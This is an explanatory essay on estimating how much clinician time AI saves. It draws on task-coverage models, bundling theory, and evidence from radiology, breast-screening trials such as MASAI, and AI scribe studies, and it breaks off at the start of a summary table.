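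In head-to-head tests, AI has matched or beaten doctors at diagnosis. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes a Harvard-led study from 2026 in which OpenAI's o1-preview did at least as well as trained physicians at triaging emergency patients, choosing tests and managing cases. OpenAI released that model in 2024 and has since released much stronger ones. In June 2025 Microsoft announced that its diagnostic system had solved up to 85 per cent of difficult cases from The New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

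These results are strong evidence that AI can work out a diagnosis once someone has written up the case. They don't cover examining the patient or noticing which details belong in the write-up, and few patients in an ordinary clinic resemble published puzzle cases. The gap between the tests and the job is smaller for radiologists, because the image arrives in a form the software can use.

Coverage for a radiologist who does no procedures could be very low or quite high, depending on how much of this evidence the forecaster accepts. Langlotz cites studies in which AI could clear up to 40 per cent of outpatient X-rays and half of screening mammograms as almost certainly normal. Suppose X-rays and mammograms take a quarter of reading time, and AI covers 40 per cent of that work and nothing else. Reading takes 44 per cent of the day, so *c* is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.44, or about 0.04. If general models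 can do all the reading and set the protocols, *c* is about 0.60. With the handover share of 0.8 and time saving of 0.5 from the clinic example, AI would save 2 per cent of hours in the low case and 24 per cent in the high case. Models are improving quickly, so a forecaster should attach a date to any value of *c* and expect later values to be higher.

### Coverage and exposure scores

Labour economists usually use exposure scores, which rate whether AI could do each task in a job description. The descriptions generally come from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, had a language model score all 19,265 O*NET task statements by whether a leading AI model could do the task to a professional standard. The average score for white-collar occupations, a group that includes health care practitioners, was 0.49.

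That number would be the wrong value for *c* in the formula, because Gan's score counts each core task twice and each supplementary task once, however long they take. If a job has four core tasks and AI can do three of them, its score is 0.75. But if the fourth task fills 60 per cent of the day, time-weighted coverage is only 0.40. Gan found that weighting tasks by importance or frequency hardly changed the scores, so they may still rank occupations reasonably well, but a headcount forecast also needs the actual level of coverage.

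The scores also measure technical feasibility, so a task can score high even if no one has seen software do it in a clinic. Gan's scores correlate at 0.80 with an earlier set that Eloundou and colleagues built around GPT-4, but at only 0.48 with a measure of what people use Anthropic's AI for in white-collar jobs.

Gan's main contribution is to separate execution (producing a first version) from evaluation (judging whether it is right). In Gan's model, people keep some of the evaluation because somebody has to certify the result and answer for it. Suppose people must keep half of the evaluation and AI already does the other half. If AI then cuts the human work of execution by 10 per cent, the remaining human work falls by 7.5 per cent in a job that is 60 per cent execution, and by 5.7 per cent in one that is 40 per cent execution.

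Clinical work doesn't fit this scheme well. Gan classifies diagnosis as evaluation and surgery as execution, yet AI has advanced much further in reading scans than in operating on people. The employment data also give the scheme limited support. White-collar occupations heavy in execution have grown more slowly since 2012, with no change in the trend after 2022 that would point to AI. The distinction still helps a forecaster record, for each covered task, who produces the first version and who checks it. When software drafts a radiology report, the radiologist checks the report instead of writing it, and the minutes spent checking reduce the time saving (*r*) rather than *c*.

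### Is a job a list of tasks?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that the method can work. In remarks that Willison quoted in 2025, he noted that the number of radiologists was growing even though, as far as he could tell, no one had identified a task at which they still beat AI. The idea that jobs are bundles of tasks might therefore be incomplete. Narayanan asks people whether they could split their own job into well-defined tasks, so that automating every task would automate the job. He suspects that most would say no, and that they find the idea plausible only for jobs they know less well.

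The radiology example is weaker than it looks, because AI that beats radiologists on test sets may still cover little of their work in hospitals, and low coverage and rising demand would make the workforce grow. The thought experiment is harder to dismiss. Dhanoa and colleagues recorded radiologists interacting with other staff six times an hour, and found that much of their work outside reading was spontaneous. Radiology Business reports that in a separate study, one neuroradiology trainee switched tasks 84 times in a four-hour shift. Radiologists have to decide which interruptions matter, and that work has no obvious place in a list of tasks.

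A forecaster can partly allow for this by using observed time instead of job descriptions, and by including a category with zero coverage for time that fits no task. The radiologists Long and Sereni studied lost 11 per cent of the day to computer problems, which a forecaster working from a job description could easily miss. The forecaster can also check the estimate against departments that already use the software. If the task list predicts a 20 per cent fall in hours per scan and those departments measure 8 per cent, the forecaster can multiply the estimate for similar departments by 0.4. The shortfall might come from unlisted work, slow checking or poor adoption, so the correction may not hold once any of these changes.

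Narayanan's objection matters most when AI covers most of a job. A few tasks missing from the list barely affect the forecast if AI covers a tenth of the job, but they may decide whether anybody still has the job if it covers nine tenths. Checking off listed tasks one by one can also underestimate how much of a job AI replaces, because an AI agent that manages a patient's blood pressure from the first reading to the last prescription may make some of those tasks unnecessary.

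## Whether those tasks can be taken out of the job

A hospital can cut a clinician's hours only if it can separate the work that AI covers from the rest of the job. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models this choice for a job with two tasks. In a weak bundle, AI does one task alone and the job narrows to the other, while in a strong bundle the worker still does both tasks and AI makes the worker better at the job by assisting with one.

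### Assisting or taking over

Suppose a doctor spends 12 minutes reading a patient's scan and 18 minutes agreeing on a treatment with the patient. If AI assists, the doctor checks its reading in 6 minutes and the whole job takes 24. If AI reads the scan alone, the doctor has to learn from its report what the scan would have shown. The time this takes is the *handover time*. If it is 2 minutes, the job takes 20 minutes, which is faster than working with AI assistance. If it is 10 minutes, the job takes 28, and it is faster for the doctor to keep reading scans with AI's help. Leaving aside the price of the software, splitting the tasks is worthwhile when the handover takes less time than checking the AI's reading.

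Whether the split reduces jobs depends on demand. Cutting the work from 30 minutes to 20 saves a third of the hours. With the same labour share, pass-through and elasticity as in the clinic example, about 4 per cent more patients come, and the hospital needs 31 per cent fewer doctors. The elasticity would have to be about 2.2 to prevent any job losses. Garicano and colleagues expect AI to substitute for workers in weak bundles only once demand is inelastic enough.

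A strong bundle does not fully protect jobs. Assistance still saves a fifth of the doctor's time, and in the earlier example the same saving eliminated 18 per cent of the clinics' jobs.

The effect on pay depends on which tasks AI takes. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) summarises a talk in which Garicano called unbundling, more than automation, the real threat to workers. If AI takes the difficult part of a job, many more people can do the rest, and pay falls. Travel agents' employment is more than 60 per cent below its dot-com peak, according to Garicano's Silicon Continent essay *The task is not the job*. But average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025, because online booking took the routine work and the remaining agents planned expensive trips.

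Bundles can also weaken over time. Garicano calls the level of ability at which AI can do a task without a person the *autonomy threshold*, and expects it to be higher in messy jobs with many connected tasks and relationships. As models improve, they pass the threshold in more jobs. Coy explains in *May Your Job Be Messy* that one person diagnoses the patient, files the paperwork and reassures the family because this avoids the cost of coordinating several people, and that AI may lower that cost enough for splitting the job to make sense. A forecast for 2035 shouldn't assume that today's strong bundles will stay strong.

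### When one failed step spoils the result

Khullar relies on the O-ring theory, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. For example, care for a patient with lung cancer succeeds only if a radiologist judges correctly from the scan how far the tumour has spread, a specialist chooses the right treatment, and the patient completes it. If each step goes right 90 per cent of the time, about 73 patients in a hundred get the right treatment and finish it (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If AI raises the accuracy of the first step to 99 per cent, the number rises to about 80.

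Better scan reading also makes the other steps more valuable. Suppose a nurse's phone calls would raise the share of patients who complete treatment from 90 to 95 per cent. The calls add about 4.1 successes per hundred patients before AI and about 4.5 afterwards, because fewer of the patients who finish treatment are on the wrong one. This gives a hospital slightly more reason to pay the nurse's salary.

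EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay by Gans, describes a further gain, the *focus mechanism*, in which people who no longer have to do one task can give more attention to the others and do them better. If the radiologist used the freed time to call patients and achieved the same improvement as the nurse, about 85 patients in a hundred would succeed. The hospital would provide better care but save no hours.

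The same multiplication can also be an argument against using clinicians. If AI did each of three steps correctly 99 per cent of the time, the whole process would succeed for 97 patients in a hundred. Giving one step to a person who is right 90 per cent of the time would lower that to 88. The person's errors reduce the success rate more when the other steps are reliable, because fewer of the patients they fail would have been failed at another step anyway.

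In real care, clinicians can repair some errors that the theory treats as final. For example, a surgeon may notice that a scan report doesn't fit the patient and ask for another reading. Clinicians who catch mistakes made by other people or by software can therefore be worth employing even if they are not the best at any single step.

### Chains of steps

The order of tasks also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps, each done by hand, by a person using AI, or by AI alone. AI can work alone only within a *chain*, a run of consecutive steps in which each output feeds the next and a person checks only the last one. Checking a chain of four steps therefore takes about as much work as checking a single step, but a longer chain is more likely to contain an error.

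Suppose a doctor writing a referral letter has to collect the test results, summarise the patient's history, pick out the findings that matter and write the letter. Each step takes 3 minutes by hand, and checking AI's version takes 2. AI gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and the doctor redoes by hand whatever fails the check. If the doctor checks every step, the letter takes 8.6 minutes on average instead of 12. If the doctor checks only the finished letter, which also takes 2 minutes, and redoes all four steps when it is wrong, the average is about 4.2 minutes.

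The second method works only if the four steps follow one another without interruption. If the doctor has to talk to the patient between steps, each step needs its own check, and the method saves 3.4 minutes instead of 7.8, although coverage is the same. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, a lecturer can hand over research, slides and examples as one block of preparation, while a tutor mixes these activities with questions from the student. By the same reasoning, AI should save more time on paperwork after a clinic than during a consultation.

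Chaining can also mean that AI does steps people do better. If AI is slightly worse than the doctor at summarising the history, letting it write the summary may still take less time than interrupting the chain. A hospital might also see almost no benefit from AI for years and then a large one after a modest improvement in accuracy. With 70 per cent accuracy at each step, the chained letter takes about 11 minutes, barely less than writing it by hand.

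Demirer and colleagues found patterns like this in data on how people use Anthropic's AI. AI-performed steps occur in consecutive runs more often than chance would predict, and AI is more likely to do a given kind of step if it also does the neighbouring ones. Where the steps AI could do are scattered through the work, it does fewer of them. This is only indirect evidence about clinical jobs, because a language model supplied the order of tasks in each occupation, and the sequences documented by people cover business processes. Checking only the end of a chain is also risky in medicine. A referral letter can read well even if the first step left out a blood test, so the doctor may need longer than 2 minutes to check it.

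### Who loses the task

Bundling tasks into one job may protect a senior clinician's job but eliminate a junior colleague's. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, starts from the observation that a job's wage reflects its most expert task. Giving a specialist simple tasks wastes expensive time, but if somebody else does them, that person has to work out what the specialist already knows. Employers weigh these two drawbacks when they decide which tasks belong in which job.

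According to Gans, AI can widen a job as well as split it. If a machine has standard inputs and outputs, so that anyone can use its results, the employer can separate the automated task from the job. If running the machine requires the worker's knowledge of the case, the job tends to expand to include more work. AI that only makes it easier to pass on what one worker knows can also move tasks between jobs without automating any of them.

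Medical scribes, for example, write notes while a doctor talks to the patient. Suppose a clinic employs ten doctors and five scribes, and software starts to draft the notes. The doctors know what each patient said, so they check the drafts themselves, and the clinic no longer needs the scribes. Five of the clinic's fifteen jobs disappear, all of them scribes' jobs. A forecast that covers only doctors would miss this loss and might show more work for doctors. The forecaster should therefore list everybody who does part of a service and calculate the hours saved for each occupation separately.

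People may also learn the senior role by doing the junior one. If software writes the first draft of every scan report, trainee radiologists get less practice, and the hospital may later lack experienced specialists even if it never cut their jobs. These arguments come mostly from models. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) reports that there is still little direct evidence of how AI changes the mix of tasks in real projects.

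### Judging a clinical job

Garicano's essay lists traits that make a bundle of tasks stronger. A forecaster can adapt them into four questions to ask about a clinical job.

- **Shared context.** Does doing one task make the worker better at another? A radiologist who has talked to the patient and read the record interprets the scan better than one who sees only the image.
- **Handover cost.** How long does it take to pass a case from AI to a person, and can anyone tell in advance which cases will need it? Silicon Continent describes a Chinese customer service company that still relies on human agents after two years with its own AI model, because a routine call can turn delicate and switching back and forth costs too much. A nurse answering a hospital's advice line has the same problem.
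- **Responsibility for the whole.** Does one person have to answer for the result? If AI drafts a report and a doctor signs it, it is hard to tell afterwards who caused an error.
- **Patient contact.** Does the patient need or want a person there? Some tasks are physical, and in others a person's attention is part of what the patient values.

| Question | Hospital radiologist | Screening reader | Nurse who reviews insurance claims |
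|---|---|---|---|
| Shared context | Considerable: symptoms, earlier treatment, what the surgeon needs to know | Little beyond earlier images and the patient's age | Mostly in the written record |
| Handover cost | High for urgent or unusual cases, low for routine scans | Low: the next step needs to know only whether to call the patient back | Low for clear approvals, higher for disputed ones |
| Responsibility for the whole | One radiologist signs the report | Often two readers and a programme share it | The nurse approves claims, and a doctor usually decides on refusals |
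| Patient contact | Some, and a lot during procedures | None | Little or none |
| Bundle | Strong for procedures and consultation, weaker for routine reading | Weak | Weak for approvals, stronger for refusals |

In Garicano's account, the hospital radiologist's job is a strong bundle because it includes talking to patients, advising surgeons and deciding hard cases. This is convincing for the job as a whole but less so for reading individual scans. Many hospitals already send their night-time scans to radiologists elsewhere, who never meet the patient or the surgeon. If people already split a job between them, handing over work is probably easy enough for AI to take part of it too. General models that read the patient's notes along with the image also reduce the advantage that on-site radiologists get from knowing the context.

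Screening readers look at images of people who mostly have no symptoms, such as women invited for a routine mammogram. They answer a narrow question and pass on a simple result, so AI could take over much of their work without disturbing the rest of the service. *Beyond autonomy* (2026) reports that *ChestLink*, which reads chest X-rays, has European approval and a sensitivity of 99.9 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal films the software flags, so software that flagged every film would score 100 per cent. To estimate the hours saved, a forecaster also needs to know how many normal films it clears.

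A nurse who reviews claims for an American insurer finds the patient's record, extracts the facts, compares them with written rules for when the insurer pays, and drafts a decision. Each step leads naturally to the next, and the nurse rarely meets the patient. Approvals are easy to hand over to AI because patients seldom complain about them. Refusals can leave a patient without treatment and lead to an appeal, so the insurer has more reason to keep a person involved. But that person may be the doctor, which would be another example of Gans's pattern, in which the senior job survives and AI does the preparatory work that the nurse used to do.

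Radiology may be a poor guide to other jobs. The LessWrong essay *radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* argues that the law protects radiologists more than the nature of their work does. To separate these two effects, a forecaster should answer the checklist as if the law allowed any arrangement, then lower the handover share for legal limits. A strong bundle mainly limits the time saving (*r*) on the remaining work, because the clinician still checks every case. In a weak bundle, *r* can come close to one.

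### Does the human check help?

This reasoning assumes that a clinician who checks AI's work improves it. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by having professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI model's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history made the assessments more accurate, but the AI predictions did not reliably do so, even though combining them correctly with the radiologists' own judgement would have helped.

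The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion. If a radiologist put the chance of pneumonia at 30 per cent and a more accurate model put it at 90, the radiologist might settle on 45 when the evidence justified a much higher figure. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of theirs, although both came from the same image. Both may be reacting to the same shadow, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent opinions. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless training or better design corrects these errors, it is usually best to give a case to either AI or a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

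The design of the software may explain part of the result. The Atlantic points out that CheXpert, an AI system for chest X-rays, could not discuss a disagreement, so a radiologist had to choose between its estimate and their own. Two doctors who disagreed could find out why, or reach a diagnosis that neither had considered. Current models can explain their answers and respond to questions, which might help, but a fluent explanation might also persuade a doctor to accept a wrong answer. The specialists in the 2004 mammography trial also trusted the software too much, when they relied on its failure to mark a film.

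In an August 2026 JAMA essay, Emanuel and co-authors extend the doubt to much of medicine, arguing that AI already matches or beats physicians at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. Once AI alone is consistently better at a task, they expect a doctor who reviews its work to make the results worse. Their main evidence is a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Pairing people with AI improved results where people alone were better than AI, and worsened them where AI alone was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone.

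*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports two reasons why doctors might make AI's results worse. People tend to override an algorithm even when they know it is more accurate, and highly trained experts do so most. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose the skill they need to check it, as researchers have found among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. The essay compares medicine with chess, where teams of people and computers eventually lost to computers playing alone.

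Some of the essay's evidence on AI's own ability comes from conditions that favour AI. Physicians preferred Google's system AMIE to human doctors at taking a medical history, by 85 per cent to 50, but the 159 consultations were simulated. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists, tested on 302 of those cases, did so in 15.9 per cent. Microsoft's diagnostic system also cost less per case than physicians did ($2,396 compared with $2,963), but those physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a 2023 trial with real patients, which is more relevant to practice, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, while those in standard care took more than 56.

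The most direct test of doctors working with AI used 461 real online visits. AI questioned the patients and recommended treatment, and physicians then saw the patients with access to those recommendations, though they may not have read them. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports that the AI's recommendations were optimal in 77.1 per cent of cases and the physicians' in 67.1 per cent. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* objects that the visits covered simple complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary, and that the doctors who judged the recommendations knew which came from AI. The software also gave no recommendation in 21 per cent of cases, so a clinic that used it alone would still need clinicians for about a fifth of its patients, probably the more difficult ones.

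Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in medicine, accepts that AI will often beat doctors when somebody has already selected the facts, and that doctors may then get in the way. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he disagrees with Emanuel about how much else doctors contribute. He compares them to a hotel doorman who is replaced by an automatic door, after which the hotel finds out that he also called taxis and kept out intruders. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that doormen don't kill anybody, whereas American doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year.

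They also dispute an Oxford study that Wachter cites, in which AI diagnosed much less accurately from lay people's descriptions of a case than from a written summary. They reasonably object that the lay people were describing somebody else's symptoms, and one turned "the worst headache of their life" into a bad headache. The 461 visits are better evidence because the patients described their own symptoms. Wachter expects AI to learn to extract the important facts from messy cases, so the remaining disagreement is about how much of a doctor's value lies outside diagnosis and choosing treatment, which none of these studies measures.

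The physician Sumant Ranji points out that many of the studies measure how well somebody carries out a step in care, such as taking a history or following a guideline, and that doing those steps better doesn't always make patients healthier. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial is a good reason to measure patients' health directly. It is weaker evidence against Emanuel's argument, because the AI advised clinicians, and Emanuel expects that arrangement to waste much of the AI's ability.

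Parsons and Rodman accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that a person must weigh each patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). John Whyte of the American Medical Association similarly told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself the practice of medicine. Even if hospitals agree, one doctor may be able to take responsibility for far more patients than now, so the need for accountability would keep some doctors employed but wouldn't determine how many.

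For each covered task, the forecaster should compare AI alone, the clinician alone and the two together, preferably on patient outcomes. If the pair does best, the forecast should include the clinician's checking time. If AI alone does best, the hospital has a medical as well as a financial reason to drop the check, and the forecast needs a second version without it. In the scan example, the doctor's 6 minutes of checking would then make the reading slower and worse. Tasks such as surgery, childbirth and colonoscopy stay with clinicians in both versions, because current robots cannot do them alone.

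## How many clinician hours are saved in practice

The clinic example assumed that AI saves half of the clinician's time on the work it takes over, after subtracting the time spent checking its output. To measure this saving (*r*) instead, a forecaster can choose a service with a clear end, such as a signed scan report or a finished visit, and add up the minutes that all clinicians spend on it before and after the AI is introduced. The total includes every clinician because AI can shift work from one to another. If software helps a junior radiologist draft reports faster but leaves more mistakes in them, the senior radiologist spends longer correcting them, which offsets some of the time the junior saves.

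False alarms also reduce the time saved. Suppose a scan takes 10 minutes to read and AI cuts this to 8. If the software raises a false alarm on 5 scans in 100, and each takes another 15 minutes to rule out, they add an average of 45 seconds per scan. The net saving is then 1.25 minutes, and *r* is 0.125 instead of 0.2.

The time clinicians spend on tasks also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a better records system, so the forecaster needs a comparison group that did not get the software. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes 3,442 doctors, some of whom used an *AI scribe*, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Users' time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per patient, while non-users' time fell from 5.0 to 4.7. The scribe therefore plausibly accounts for only 0.2 of the 0.5 minutes. This method, called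 *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the comparison group's change from the users' change and assumes that both groups would have changed equally without AI.

Researchers who time the whole service measure the hours saved per service (*m*), which already includes coverage (*c*) and the handover share (*a*). Multiplying *m* by *c* and *a* would count both twice.

### Scans for blood clots in the lungs

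Hours saved are hard to estimate from hospital records, as the largest American study of this kind shows. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. They tracked 117,063 scans and the 389 radiologists who signed the reports at eight sites of one academic health system. The sites installed the software at different times between August 2019 and July 2022. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert.

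The average time from ordering the scan to diagnosis changed little, from 3.57 hours before the software to 3.72 after, while the number of these scans each radiologist read per month rose from 5.3 to 10.4. Patients' death rates also hardly changed. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think AI may have improved the workflow, for example by sorting cases faster or acting as a second reader.

These figures don't yet show that AI saved any hours. Most of the time from order to diagnosis is spent waiting for the scanner and then for a radiologist. A typical radiologist took about 15 minutes to finish a drafted report, so the work per scan could have changed a lot without visibly changing a 3.6-hour average. At 15 minutes each, 10.4 scans a month take less than three hours, so the comparison leaves out nearly all of the radiologist's work.

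The rise in scans per radiologist could also be explained by doctors ordering many more scans. The total was 16 per cent higher with the software than before it, but the earlier period lasted 7.4 years and the later one at most 5.2, so scans per year rose by about two thirds or more. The difference in lengths also explains most of the apparent fall in the number of radiologists, from 309 to 187. Each radiologist appears in the data for an average of 1.7 years in both periods, which implies that roughly 70 people were reading these scans at any one time before the software and 60 afterwards. A similar number of radiologists could have read more scans because AI saved them time, or because they worked longer or did less of something else.

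The evidence for faster sorting is also weak. For the typical radiologist, 99.7 per cent of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan. The software was supposed to move scans with a clot up the queue, but patients who had one got their diagnosis in 3.61 hours on average, compared with 3.23 before. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which an emergency department reported results no faster nine months after installing similar software.

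Checking the software's flags probably took little time. Radiologists rejected 16 per cent of the clots that the software flagged, but these rejected flags occurred in only 1.7 per cent of all scans. The rejection rate fell from 30 per cent in the first year to 12 per cent by the second. Radiologists may have learned when the software was right, or they may have stopped questioning it, in which case the time saved on checking puts patients at risk.

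Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave causal estimates to later work that will use the staggered rollout. Comparing sites that already had the software with sites still waiting for it in the same months would control for the general growth in scans. To estimate the hours saved, they would also need to measure how long radiologists spend on each scan.

### Chest scans at two Beijing hospitals

In *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the time from loading the images to submitting the draft for 185,044 CT reports from two Beijing hospitals, Anzhen and Tsinghua Changgung. Both hospitals had installed software that finds and measures lung nodules and drafts the text describing them. About 79,000 of the reports were for chest scans. The rest, mainly head and abdominal scans, were the comparison group because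 the software did not read them. The same 74 radiologists wrote both kinds of report.

| | Before AI | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anzhen, chest scans | 9.22 min | 8.46 min | 6.63 min |
| Anzhen, other scans | 7.36 min | 7.30 min | 7.39 min |
| Changgung, chest scans | 6.09 min | 7.18 min | not available |
| Changgung, other scans | 7.70 min | 7.90 min | not available |

At Anzhen, chest reports took 0.70 minutes less in the first year, relative to the other scans, and 2.66 minutes less in the second. The second-year saving of about 28 per cent is close to the 27 per cent average in a 2024 meta-analysis of AI-assisted image reading, but well short of the saving at iKang, a Chinese health-check company where reading time halved. At Changgung, chest reports took 0.90 minutes longer, a difference that could be due to chance.

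One possible reason for the gap is how long each hospital had used its software. Changgung installed its software in June 2021, two and a half years after Anzhen, so the data cover only its first year of use, when radiologists may still have been double-checking the results. Anzhen's radiologists were also more senior, which may have helped them adapt, and the hospitals used products from different suppliers. Liu and colleagues favour the learning explanation, but they found no reliable difference between junior and senior radiologists in how much AI helped.

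The hospitals' starting points may matter just as much. Before AI, a chest report took three minutes longer at Anzhen than at Changgung. Even in its second year with the software, Anzhen was slower than Changgung had been without it. A department that already works quickly may have less time to save, so a forecast that applied Anzhen's 28 per cent everywhere could overstate the savings.

Liu and colleagues also report a combined result for both hospitals, in which chest reports took 0.86 minutes longer with AI. This is probably because Anzhen, where chest reports took longer, contributed 21 per cent of them before AI and 75 per cent afterwards. That shift raised the average even though reporting at Anzhen got faster, so the separate results for each hospital are a better guide.

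The study timed only first drafts by junior radiologists on day shifts, not the senior radiologist's review. In earlier research on the same software, the team found slightly more false positives at first but stable accuracy after review, so the extra burden on seniors was probably small, though the team did not measure it in minutes.

### Breast screening with one reader or two

Most European breast-screening programmes use *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. This makes it unusually easy to save radiologists' time with AI, because a programme can drop one reader and still have a radiologist examine every image. If a share *s* of mammograms needs one reader instead of two, the number of readings falls by a fraction *s* ÷ 2.

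The best evidence comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. The software marked suspicious areas and sent mammograms with a low or intermediate risk of cancer to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. About 90 per cent of these mammograms went to a single reader, so the formula predicts 45 per cent fewer readings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports an actual reduction of 44 per cent. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it.

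Finding more cancers at screening is a clear benefit only if screening also misses fewer dangerous ones. The trial therefore counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which gives the trial's final results, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI was not meaningfully worse. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for double reading. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women.

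MASAI is much stronger evidence than the hospital records because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI, but its 44 per cent figure is for readings, not hours. Radiologists may take longer over a mammogram when they know nobody else will look at it. Screening also creates work after the reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists recalled 2.2 per cent of the AI group and 2.0 per cent of the others. Recalled women need more images and sometimes a biopsy, and those with cancer need treatment.

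Programmes that adopted AI outside randomised trials report somewhat smaller savings. Denmark's screening programme cut radiologists' reading by 33.5 per cent and recalls by about 20 per cent, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, so AI also reduced follow-up work there. In the UK, the GEMINI study, published as *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, found that AI could save up to 31 per cent of reading while detecting 10.4 per cent more cancers. Newer equipment or differences between the women screened might explain part of the Danish change. Still, for programmes that use two readers per mammogram, it seems reasonable to assume that AI cuts readings by 30 to 45 per cent.

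England began a larger trial, EDITH, in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial's ISRCTN registry entry lists three arms at about 30 centres, with clinic days assigned at random. The researchers plan to compare the cost of two human readers with the cost of using AI to replace the second reader or select which mammograms need one. At least one radiologist will still read every mammogram (Zhang, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, 2026), so AI cannot cut readings by much more than half. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

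Double reading with AI does not always save time. Some programmes have tested the software as a third reader, sending the cases it flags to a meeting of radiologists even if both human readers saw nothing. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes this arrangement in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, where three readers did better than two. It may benefit patients, but both radiologists still read every case, and the meeting has more cases to discuss.

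In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reader to drop. AI can save time only by making the one reader faster or replacing them. *ESR Essentials*, a European guide to AI in breast imaging, cites a reader study in which radiologists were slightly more accurate with AI but took about the same time per case (149 seconds with it and 146 without). MASAI's 44 per cent therefore can't be assumed to apply to American clinics.

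### Notes written by AI

AI scribes have spread faster than any image-reading product, and they affect almost every specialty. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarises the largest comparison, in which Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, including 1,809 who adopted a scribe. Relative to the others, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the records system overall per eight hours of scheduled appointments. Some of the time saved on notes may have gone to other work in the records, though the difference between the two figures is within the margin of error.

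The saving of 13.4 minutes is 2.8 per cent of the scheduled time, so *m* is about 0.03. In the veterans' clinics that Deeds and colleagues observed, note-writing took 23 per cent of a session. If software can write all of those notes (*c* = 0.23) and adopters used it for two thirds of their visits (*a* = 0.67), this value of *m* implies that *r* is roughly 0.18. That is only about a third of the value in the clinic example, mostly because clinicians still read and correct the drafts, and before they had the software they often typed notes while the patient was talking.

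Adopters saw 0.49 more patients a week than they otherwise would have, according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*. For a clinician with 40 scheduled hours and half-hour visits, that is an increase of 0.6 per cent. The extra visits take up about 15 of the 67 minutes that the scribe frees each week, so most of the saved time did not become extra visits. At the $150 charge in the clinic example, they would bring in about $3,400 per clinician over a 46-week year. More detailed notes might also let the clinic bill more for each visit, but that would not change the hours worked.

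The evidence that clinicians go home earlier comes from smaller projects. *Beyond human ears* cites one with 45 clinicians from 17 specialties, in which documentation time fell by a median of 2.6 minutes per appointment and after-hours work in the records fell by 29 per cent. In a randomised trial of two products, DAX and Nabla, both improved doctors' scores on a well-being questionnaire, and DAX also made their work feel less demanding. These benefits may keep some doctors from leaving, but doctors can score better without working fewer hours.

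Emergency doctors might save more time because they see patients back to back. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that documentation took 73 seconds less per patient with a scribe, a reduction of 28 per cent. A doctor who used the scribe for all 20 patients in an eight-hour shift would save about 24 minutes, or 5 per cent of the shift. The study compared visits with and without the scribe, and doctors may have chosen to use it for conversations that were easy to record.

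### From the task to the job

| Setting | Measure | Change with AI | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung clot scans, one US health system | Time from order to diagnosis | 0.15 hours longer | Earlier years only |
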